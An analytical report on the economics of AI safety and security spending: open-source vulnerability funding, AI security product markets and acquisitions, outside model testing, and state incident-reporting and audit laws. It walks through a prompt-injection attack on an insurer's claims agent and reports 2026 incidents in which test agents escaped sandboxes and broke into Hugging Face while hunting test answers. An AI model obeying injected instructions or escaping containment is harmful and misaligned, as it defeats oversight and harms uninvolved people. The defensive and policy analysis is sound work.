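In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to help maintainers cope. Gartner's forecast of security spending for the year was about 20,000 times as much. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem, but OpenSSF could help overworked maintainers process the reports.

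Some of Alpha-Omega's money pays for people who do that work. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* lists 26 resident security engineers in 11 open-source communities, such as those around the Rust and PHP programming languages. The engineers check reports before passing them on and help maintainers write fixes. Extrapolating from short surveys, Alpha-Omega projects that they will handle about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly 11 per engineer per week.

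The engineers had plenty of work in these communities. Drupal, a free system for building websites, published 256 security advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months combined. In the community around the Erlang and Elixir languages, monthly CVEs rose from one in January to 80 in August. The engineers started in May on six-month contracts, which Alpha-Omega has renewed once. Maintainers will need help beyond those contracts if the reports keep coming.

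Companies have also formed coalitions to share the work. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced in June, includes Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Anthropic and OpenAI. Members supply staff for a joint response team and plan to return fixes to the original projects on terms the maintainers accept. They avoid repeating each other's work, though companies outside the group will get the fixes too.

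Other efforts are closer to ordinary products. According to Poireault, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May for Red Hat's business customers, with $5 billion of backing. That is 400 times the March grants, though the two sums may cover very different kinds of work. The security company Chainguard started another project, Athena. Chainguard's security chief said banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix".

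Such customers will pay to fix flaws in the software they use. This is more encouraging than OpenSSL's experience before 2014, because the repair itself is now what is being sold. Non-customers benefit only if the fix also reaches the original project. Customers may also have little interest in refactoring code that hasn't yet caused them trouble.

The US government's answer is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that grew out of a June executive order. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that Gold Eagle's software checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes the valid ones to CISA's existing system for coordinating disclosure. This could spare maintainers the repeated reports that Torvalds complained about. But the White House (2026) says Gold Eagle uses "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it brings no new money for maintainers.

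The security executive Jacob Krell warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that coordination "does not create the engineers" who deploy fixes. Federal agencies were already missing deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were known to be using. Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Germany has taken a more direct approach through a public body, the Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds projects including OpenSSL.

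AI may eventually make fixing vulnerabilities much easier as well. Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. AI can also do more of the sorting. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

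TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* cautions that in some earlier studies, most AI-generated fixes caused more problems than they solved. Newer models may do better, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept each change. After the xz backdoor, maintainers have good reason to be wary of useful code from strangers, and somebody has to pay for the time it takes to check it carefully.

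### Why Google pays for Project Zero

Google pays for public security research even though other companies can free-ride on it. In July 2014, three months after Heartbleed, it announced Project Zero, a team of full-time researchers who look for flaws in widely used software, including products made by competitors such as Apple and Microsoft. They report each flaw to the software's maker, normally allow 90 days for a fix, and then publish the details. In 2018, Project Zero and other researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that affected processors in most of the world's computers.

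Google benefits from the team because people reach its services through other companies' software. A flaw in Windows or an iPhone can expose a Gmail account even if Google has made no mistake. Google may therefore lose enough from such flaws to gain from funding the team alone, just as a large firm could gain from paying for an audit of shared code that benefits everyone. The team also brings Google prestige and makes it easier to hire good researchers.

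Google's interests also shape what the team works on. The team has little reason to study software that is important to hospitals but hardly affects Google's users. Publishing flaws after 90 days pressures Apple or Microsoft to assign more engineers to fix them, but an unpaid maintainer may have nobody to assign.

### The four questions

| | Maintaining open-source code | Bug bounties | Project Zero |
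|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss fall on the buyer? | Only a small part; flaws harm everyone who uses the code | Largely, when a company pays for flaws in its own products | Partly, because flaws in other companies' software expose Google's users |
| Can others benefit without paying? | Yes, anyone can use the corrected code | Yes, other users of the software do | Yes, including Google's competitors |
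| Can the buyer tell whether it works? | Poorly; Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years | It can verify a flaw, but checking false reports is costly | It can count the flaws found, but not the attacks prevented |
| Does anything require it? | Rarely | Rarely | No |

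## What companies buy today to make AI safe and secure

A company has little reason to pay to fix code that thousands of others also use, but it has a strong reason to worry about a chatbot leaking its own customers' records. Vendors now sell products meant to prevent such leaks, mostly to ordinary businesses that want to control how their staff and software use AI. Some governments and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also pay outsiders to test the models.

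### How much businesses spend

In August 2026, Gartner forecast $2.8 billion of spending on securing AI for the year and $4.8 billion for 2027.

| Segment | 2026 | 2027 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508m | $851m | 18% |
| AI usage control | $433m | $749m | 15% |
| AI governance platforms | $275m | $462m | 10% |
| AI gateways | $251m | $429m | 9% |
| Other | $1,368m | $2,292m | 48% |
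| Total | $2,835m | $4,783m | 100% |

Gartner calls application security the largest category, but "other" is almost three times as large, and the press release doesn't explain what it contains.

The total covers software and platforms that protect AI systems and their use, according to Okoone's *The $4.8 billion AI-security forecast points to a changing security architecture*. It leaves out security products that use AI to catch hackers. It probably also leaves out consultants who attack AI systems by hand and the safety researchers AI developers employ.

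Gartner also publishes a much larger figure, $51.3 billion for "AI cybersecurity" in 2026. Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports that 94.5% of this pays for AI that defends companies against ordinary attacks. The remaining $2.8 billion matches the August forecast, so using the larger figure as the market for making AI safe overstates that market by a factor of about 18.

How small the market looks depends on what it is compared with. The next table compares it with Gartner's May forecast for all AI spending (2026) and its July forecast for AI models and platforms (2026).

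| Compared with | Spending in 2026 | Securing AI as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All information security | $247.5bn | 1.1% |
| All AI | $2,596bn | 0.11% |
| All AI except infrastructure | $1,164bn | 0.24% |
| AI models and platforms | $64.3bn | 4.4% |

Hobbhahn gives 5% as the lower end of IT security's share of IT spending. The last row comes close to that, but his ratio counts all IT spending, including hardware, so it is fairer to compare spending on securing AI with all AI spending. The market for securing AI would have to be $130 billion to reach 5% of all AI spending, about 46 times its forecast size.

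One reason for the gap is that Gartner counts ordinary firewalls and login systems elsewhere, although they also protect AI. Another is that much of the AI money is going into data centres, and companies are not yet using most of that capacity in their own business. The gap may therefore narrow. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026) gives Gartner's forecast for 2030 as about $16 billion, or 4.4% of all security spending.

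### How far to trust the forecast

Gartner earns money from both sides of this market. It advises companies on what to buy, and its August press release advertises services for technology vendors. Palo Alto Networks' *GMs*, a marketing page from one of the largest security vendors, offers visitors a Gartner report on how to "secure your market share". Vendors like large forecasts, which gives Gartner some reason to produce them. But the buyers who pay for its advice would lose patience with badly wrong numbers.

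Forecasters disagree, which is a better reason for caution. McKinsey's *The cybersecurity provider’s next opportunity* forecast that spending on securing AI would grow from $122 million to $255 million by 2027. Gartner's forecast for 2027 is 19 times as high. McKinsey used data from 2024, before many companies had AI agents to protect, and may have defined the market more narrowly.

Even Gartner's own figures are hard to reconcile. Its *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million, but the August table lists $275 million for governance platforms. The earlier figure may include more than platforms. The forecasts are good enough to show a market of at most a few billion dollars, but a growth rate like 68.7% is unreliable.

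### What happens to a request

Suppose a claims handler at a health insurer pastes a long medical report into a public chatbot to get a summary. Usage-control software recognises the website as an AI service and detects the patient's details in the text. It can block the message, remove the patient's name or redirect the employee to a chatbot the insurer has approved.

Companies often need usage control first. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Winning the AI Race Starts with the Right Security Platform*, Gartner recommends starting there and then protecting the AI applications a company builds itself. Palo Alto Networks sells both products, but the order makes sense because employees can use public chatbots before their employer has built any AI applications.

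Now suppose the insurer builds an AI agent that reads claims sent by email and can approve payments of up to $1,000. A fraudster submits a claim with a hidden instruction to approve it and forward the last 50 claims to an outside address. Security specialists call this prompt injection, in which someone with no authority over an AI system slips instructions into the material it reads. It can work because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the fraudster's email as text, and may not distinguish between them.

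The agent sends the email to the model through a gateway. BriefGlance's *Gartner Highlights AI Gateways as Critical Enterprise Infrastructure* quotes Gartner's definition of a gateway as an intermediary between applications and AI models. In this example, the gateway checks which agent sent the request, whether that agent may use this model and whether it has exceeded its budget.

A guardrail, software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model, then scans the email for hidden instructions. If it misses them, the model may output an instruction for the agent to pay the claim and forward the files. A second guardrail compares these actions with the insurer's rules and stops the agent from sending the files to an outside address. It may still let the payment through, because the agent has permission to approve small claims.

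The system logs the email, the model's reply and the blocked action, and alerts the security team. The team can cancel the payment and look for other claims from the same person. A governance platform keeps a list of the insurer's AI systems, checks whether they follow company policy and collects records for auditors.

| Product | Harm it can prevent | Who would have borne it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage control | Staff give confidential data to an outside AI service | The company and the people the data describes |
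| Gateway | An agent uses an unapproved model or runs up a large bill | Mostly the company |
| Guardrail | An agent obeys a stranger or gives a harmful answer | The company, if it loses money; its customers, if their data leaks or the answer misleads them |
| Log and alert | An attack continues unnoticed | The company and the next people the attacker targets |
| Governance platform | The company fails an audit or loses track of an AI system | Mostly the company, though people affected by an unchecked system may also suffer |

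A company can buy these products separately or together. Gartner (2026) expects more than half of enterprises to use a combined "AI security platform" by 2028.

### How well the controls work

A guardrail that looks for suspicious text will miss some attacks and flag some harmless requests. Suppose the insurer's agents handle 100,000 requests a day, ten of which contain an attack. A guardrail that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests will catch nine or ten attacks a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a hundred will be for a real attack, and the security team may start ignoring the alerts, as Target's staff may have done in 2013.

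Limits on what an agent can do are more dependable. If the agent can't email anyone outside the company, the fraudster can't get the files that way, however well the hidden sentence is written. But the agent can't email customers either, which makes it less useful. Gartner predicts that by 2029, more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls and prompt injection, which suggests that companies will often give agents more access than is safe.

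As with antivirus software, the buyer can count what these products block but not what they miss. The products can still sell, partly because an insurer loses its own money when its agent pays fraudulent claims.

### Who bought the start-ups

Established security companies have been buying the start-ups that make these products. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and used its technology in a product called AI Defense. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and added it to Prisma AIRS, its platform for securing AI. F5 bought CalypsoAI, which made guardrails, for $180 million the same year.

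The purchases continued in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's monthly *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) reported several in February alone. The table below shows what some buyers said they would do with the products.

| Buyer | Start-up | What the buyer planned |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Cyata | Help customers find and control their AI agents |
| Proofpoint | Acuvity | Show customers how staff and agents use AI, and enforce rules |
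| Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Extend Prisma AIRS to AI tools on employees' computers |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Build its tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | Use it as the gateway in Prisma AIRS |
| Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Add security and compliance features to its AI development platform |
| Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Bring in its team to strengthen security around Anthropic's models |

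The details of the Promptfoo, Portkey and Opaque purchases come from Infosecurity Magazine's March, April and October columns, respectively. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) covers the only other deal that the February column doesn't include.

Buyers often keep prices private, so some are known only from estimates or press reports. Palo Alto Networks planned to buy Koi Security, which had raised only $48 million from investors, for an estimated $400 million (Globes, 2026). SailPoint bought Entro, an AI agent security startup, for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026). Cyera intended to buy Oasis for about $1 billion (Palmer, 2026).

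Those three prices add up to $1.6 billion, more than half of what Gartner expects all customers to spend on securing AI in 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of what these start-ups sell may fall outside Gartner's category, but the buyers are evidently paying for growth they expect later.

Other deals have less to do with AI than the headlines suggest. In October, Proofpoint agreed to pay $6.3 billion for Varonis, which Infosecurity Magazine calls an AI security specialist. The products the magazine describes prevent leaks and control who can see a company's data, and companies have long had reasons other than AI to buy them. Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, completed in March, was mainly about cloud security.

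A start-up gains a large sales force when an established vendor buys it. McKinsey surveyed and interviewed more than 200 security leaders and found that customers turn first to their existing vendors to secure AI, and look elsewhere if those vendors can't do it. A start-up should therefore find it easier to sell through Palo Alto Networks or Check Point than alone. But once a vendor bundles the start-up's product with its other products, outsiders can no longer see how many customers wanted it.

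OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different concern, because OpenAI now owns a tool that customers may use to judge OpenAI's products. Promptfoo said that a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, already used its tools to test AI systems. Some of those systems presumably run on models from OpenAI or its competitors. OpenAI has a reason to make the tests good, since safer agents are easier to sell, but less reason to publicise a test that its models fail.

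### What one founder managed to sell

One founder left a government cyber-intelligence agency to start a company that would study the dangers of AI and help organisations deal with them. The founder's country had no grant funding for such work at the time, and the evidence of the danger was classified. Most organisations had little interest in highly capable AI or its long-term risks, but they wanted help with data privacy, regulation, governance and damage to their reputation, so the founder sold them that.

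The company also trains corporate security teams. It advertises the course as a way to learn about compliance and risk management and improve job prospects, but the lessons cover attacks on AI and the dangers of more advanced systems as well. The founder says that by the end, participants are often alarmed about AI safety and want to do something about it.

The last claim deserves some scepticism because the founder makes money from the course and the participants' employers chose to pay for it. The account of what customers refused to buy is more believable, since founders rarely gain from admitting that nobody wanted their original product.

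The buyers' choices also make sense. A bank that leaks its customers' data may have to pay for notices, lawsuits and fines. But if an advanced AI system caused a disaster across the economy, the bank would bear only a small part of the loss, and nothing it could buy for its own network would have done much to prevent the disaster.

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, is more hopeful about start-ups. In an essay co-written by a former trainee who was building an AI safety company, it calls revenue "a reality check" that grant-funded research often lacks. A researcher can spend years on a tool that no company would use, but a start-up that builds one runs out of money. The essay concedes that safety products can be hard to sell.

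Revenue is a good test of whether customers want a product, but a poorer test of whether it makes AI safer, as the trade in quick SOC 2 reports shows. The founder's original idea also failed the revenue test, but customers may have rejected it because most of the benefit would have gone to other people.

### Selling to AI developers and governments

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, sells to AI developers. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* describes how its staff get access to unreleased models and look for ways people could misuse them. The staff also test whether a model can find security flaws or get past defences, in an environment that is supposed to have no internet connection.

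In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached the internet during such tests. Irregular attributed all three cases to the same fault in its test environment, and said they did not involve a sophisticated attack. It later accepted part of the responsibility but said how its customers had set up their software had contributed.

The publicity doesn't seem to have hurt sales. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported in September that the company was raising money at more than three times its reported valuation of $450 million a year earlier, though the terms were not final. Irregular's technology chief, Omer Nevo, said the company had expanded its work with the leading developers, also worked with governments, and had 50 employees. The developers may have considered the fault minor or had few other suppliers to choose from.

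Neither article gives Irregular's revenue, and its $1.5 billion valuation is a poor substitute. That valuation would imply annual revenue of $75 million if investors paid 20 times revenue, but only $15 million if they paid 100 times, which is possible for a fast-growing AI company.

Funding rounds are also poor evidence of demand at other safety companies. Gray Swan sells red-teaming, which is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find how it fails. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's employer, combines research on deception with monitoring tools. Judging demand for this work would require knowing how much each company earns from businesses, developers and governments separately. Selling a monitoring tool to banks, for example, would not show that anyone is paying for research on deception.

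Selling to frontier developers is risky for a small company because there are so few of them. Suppose ten developers and government agencies each spend $20 million a year on outside testing. A thousand businesses spending $200,000 each would match that $200 million total, and there are many more businesses than that to sell to. A testing company that earns the same amount from each of the ten would also lose a tenth of its revenue if one left over a harsh report.

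Developers can also test their models themselves or buy a company that sells testing tools, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo. Such an acquisition may improve the developer's own models, but it can leave competitors and governments with one fewer independent supplier.

### The four questions

| | Controls on a company's own AI use | AI governance platforms | Outside testing of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
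| Does the loss fall on the buyer? | Largely, for fraud and leaked secrets; customers share the harm when their data leaks | Partly; the company bears fines and failed audits, but other people bear much of the harm from a bad system | Only partly; a dangerous model could harm people who never dealt with its developer |
| Can others benefit without paying? | The company's customers do, but other companies need their own controls | To a small extent; each company needs its own records | Yes, everyone the model affects does |
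| Can the buyer tell whether it works? | It can count blocked requests, but not missed attacks | It can check that its records are complete, but not whether its AI is safer | It can confirm a flaw that testers find, but a clean result proves little |
| Does anything require it? | Sometimes a customer or an insurer | AI laws increasingly call for the records, though not for a particular product | Some laws require testing, but developers can often do it themselves |

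## AI incidents, reporting duties and audit laws as sources of demand

A business can buy guardrails for its own AI agents, but it can do little about a developer that loses control of a model during testing, as happened several times in 2026. State legislators had already begun requiring developers to report serious incidents, and Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Most of these rules are too new to have created much business, so for now their wording is the best guide to what developers will have to buy.

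### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites a later lawsuit as saying that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

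The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face had to investigate the attack. This is an externality much like that of an ordinary data breach, except that the victim had no dealings with the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July, though no breach-disclosure law required it to. Those laws apply to the organisation that held the exposed data, so at most they could have made Hugging Face notify people.

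Like Target, OpenAI had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

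Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI said it would isolate its tests more strictly, tighten limits on internet access and add monitoring. A developer can do much of this with its own engineers, so outside suppliers may not earn anything from these changes.

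In its running account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) says it worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, to assess the models' behaviour. They published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Much like Target's security assessment, this review was too narrow, because the warning signs had come weeks earlier.

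This is weak evidence of a market. CrowdStrike already sold help with ordinary break-ins, and the involvement of two non-profits gives little indication of what a developer would pay a commercial auditor.

Developers have also promised evaluators more regular access. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. If both keep their word, a few evaluators will have steady work for only as long as the companies want them there.

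### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

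The fines alone might not matter much to OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, but a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

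A large award would shift some of the loss onto the developer, much as the Federal Reserve made banks bear losses from faulty cash machines. The developer could then choose whether to spend money on engineers, monitoring software or outside testers. But the case has only just begun, and the allegations are unproven.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

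According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law doesn't cover ordinary businesses that buy AI products.

The break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted as a critical safety incident. Illinois modelled its law, SB 315, on California's. Under the engrossed bill, a version from before the governor signed it (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage. Nothing suggests that the break-in came close to either.

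Another provision in the bill might apply if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about both conditions. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked experts whether reporting should expand to cover loss-of-control events, so state officials seem to see a gap too.

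Illinois also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and the public will get only anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2029. Like the confidential reports under CIRCIA, the federal incident-reporting law, these reports may help officials but will create little customer pressure on developers.

Reporting rules could still lead developers to buy tools for logging and monitoring agents, since a company needs records to explain an incident within 72 hours. However, the Illinois reporting period starts only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so a developer that monitors its agents carelessly will find fewer incidents to report.

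### What Illinois requires of an audit

Illinois is the only one of these states to require an audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028.

Under the engrossed bill, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

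Under these terms, a developer can't offer an auditor a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year if the report is harsh. Payment-card security and SOC 2 have the same problem with paid auditors.

The auditor's main job is to say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The bill lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, but leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer. If a developer promised 1,000 hours of safety testing for each model and did only 900, the auditor would have to consider whether it had broken its commitments. A developer that promised ten hours and completed them would raise no such concern. Since developers must publish their frameworks, critics could at least point out that ten hours is too few.

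The fines are another weakness. They have the same limits as New York's, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, a developer would save money by skipping it and paying the fine, provided a court counted each missed audit as one violation. Developers will probably comply anyway to avoid bad publicity, but the fine gives them no reason to pay for a thorough audit instead of a cheap one. A shop that defies the card networks can lose the ability to take cards, a much more serious threat.

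### California's register of auditors

California has started by regulating AI auditors. AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register with the state from January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for the same matters at the audited company during the previous 12 months. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years.

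The other law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher status as "independent verification organizations". Newsom has ordered officials to publish the entry criteria by May 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write standards for the audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, applicants propose their own metrics and methods, and the state considers existing standards when it decides whom to approve.

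The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* states that no company has to hire one of these organisations, but it offers a possible reward for doing so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The reward resembles the exemption for encrypted data in breach-disclosure laws, but it is less certain, because a court may give an audit little weight. The reward could also give companies that want protection in court a reason to choose auditors who are unlikely to find serious problems, because an audit that finds them might help the person suing.

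### Europe and the White House accord

The European Union can impose larger fines on developers than Illinois can. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 200 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois.

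The act's strictest rules apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and report serious incidents. They can do the testing themselves, but under the code of practice that accompanies the act, they should generally use outside evaluators too. The exceptions include developers that have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

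Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord could create customers for auditors sooner than Illinois will, but it is voluntary and unenforceable. Tam notes in *United States* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or testing before release, but none has become law.

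| Rule | What a developer must buy | Who pays | Who decides what counts as good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Nothing specific | – | Mostly the developer, in its framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing specific | – | Mostly the developer, though the state will review frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | A yearly audit from an independent auditor | The developer | Mostly the developer, because the auditor checks its framework |
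| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Nothing, but an audit may help in court | The audited company | The auditor proposes methods and the state approves the auditor |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Testing, from its own staff or outside evaluators | The developer | The developer and the Commission, guided by the code of practice |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An external auditor, if it keeps its promise | Presumably the company | Probably the company and its auditor |

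### Is anyone buying yet?

It is too early to tell whether these laws have increased spending. Illinois's first mandatory audits are more than a year away, and California's register has not opened. OpenAI sought outside help in the summer in response to the incident, and the September promises came before any law required an outside evaluator.

The number of possible customers is also small. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold today, with about 30 projected by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But Illinois requires one audit per developer, so more models from the same companies will not bring auditors more clients. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, auditors would earn $50 million, less than 2% of what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI in 2026.

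Researchers may also find it hard to measure the effect later. Economists could study breach-disclosure laws because states adopted them at different times. But the new AI laws apply wherever people can use a developer's models, and every major developer has users in Illinois, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### A useful trade or more paperwork?

Supporters of the audit laws expect a profession to develop around them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, which investigate a company's claims so that others can rely on them. AI auditing could become a large trade if it develops as accounting did, but accountants check accounts against detailed rules that the company didn't write, and AI auditors don't yet have equivalent rules.

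Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes a more modest case for SB 53. It argues that legislating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Letting developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence gives the state something to check and a basis for later rules. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, so he has an interest in how much freedom developers get. The argument is still reasonable, because the Orange Book's early choices burdened computer companies for a long time.

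The Illinois audits may also be easier to judge than SOC 2 reports. Hundreds of SOC 2 reports could be nearly identical without anyone noticing, because each went to a different company's customers. There will be only a few AI audits a year, and journalists, researchers and competitors will be able to read the published versions of all of them. How much they can learn will depend on how heavily developers redact those versions.

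The case for expecting paperwork depends on who writes the framework and who hires the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. His remark is more credible because he was describing his own line of work. A commercial auditor that relied on fees from five or ten developers would probably be under more pressure.

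In November, California officials and outside experts proposed changes to address both problems. The state would set compulsory safety standards and license the auditors. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that auditors would test models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials would also consider assigning auditors to developers, so that an auditor would not have to please the company it examined. Another proposal would cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours.

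These are only recommendations, and California's legislators cannot introduce bills to enact them until they return on 7 December. One recommendation, a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing for AI, may work against the others. If audits remain voluntary, the higher price will discourage some companies from commissioning them.

Governments could also do the testing themselves. In comments on a proposal for federal testing before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are roughly five frontier developers. But government evaluations under the Orange Book were slow, and government testing of AI could be too.

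Money is another obstacle. The think tank Third Way says the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, is short of staff and resources. New York has started a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI, with $55 million in donations and capital. That is slightly more than the ten developers in the example would spend on audits in a year, and the centre does not need any of them as a customer.

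### The four questions

| | Incident reporting | Compulsory audits in Illinois | Voluntary audits in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss fall on the buyer? | Only partly; the break-in at Hugging Face harmed another company | Only partly, because a catastrophe would harm people far beyond the developer | Partly, if victims can sue |
| Can others benefit without paying? | Yes, if officials pass on what they learn | Yes, anyone can read the published report | Yes, if the company publishes the findings or fixes what the auditor finds |
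| Can the buyer tell whether it works? | It can count the incidents it detects, but not those it misses | It can learn whether it followed its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough | It can see the findings, but not how much weight a court will give the audit |
| Does anything require it? | Yes, in California, and from 2027 in New York and Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | No |

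## Which AI safety work will find paying customers

Illinois will create customers for AI audits by requiring them. Most other safety work isn't required by law, but the history of cybersecurity gives some idea of who might pay for it. The table lists one purchase from each of the six cases.

| Case | Does the loss fall on the buyer? | Can others benefit without paying? | Can the buyer tell whether it works? | Does anything require it? | Who mainly paid |
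|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards: payment-card rules | Partly | Yes, banks and shoppers | Poorly | Yes, contracts | Merchants |
| Disclosure laws: encrypting customer data | Partly | Yes, customers | Partly | No, but the laws reward it | Companies holding the data |
| Insurance: controls that insurers ask for | Partly | Yes, people whose data the company holds | Somewhat | The insurer | Policyholders |
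| Vulnerability databases: the CVE list | Only partly | Yes, everyone, including security companies | It can count entries but hardly judge them | No | The US government |
| Cryptography: designing and attacking ciphers | Only a small part | Yes, once the work is public | It can verify an attack, but not that a cipher is safe | Rarely | Governments and a few large companies |
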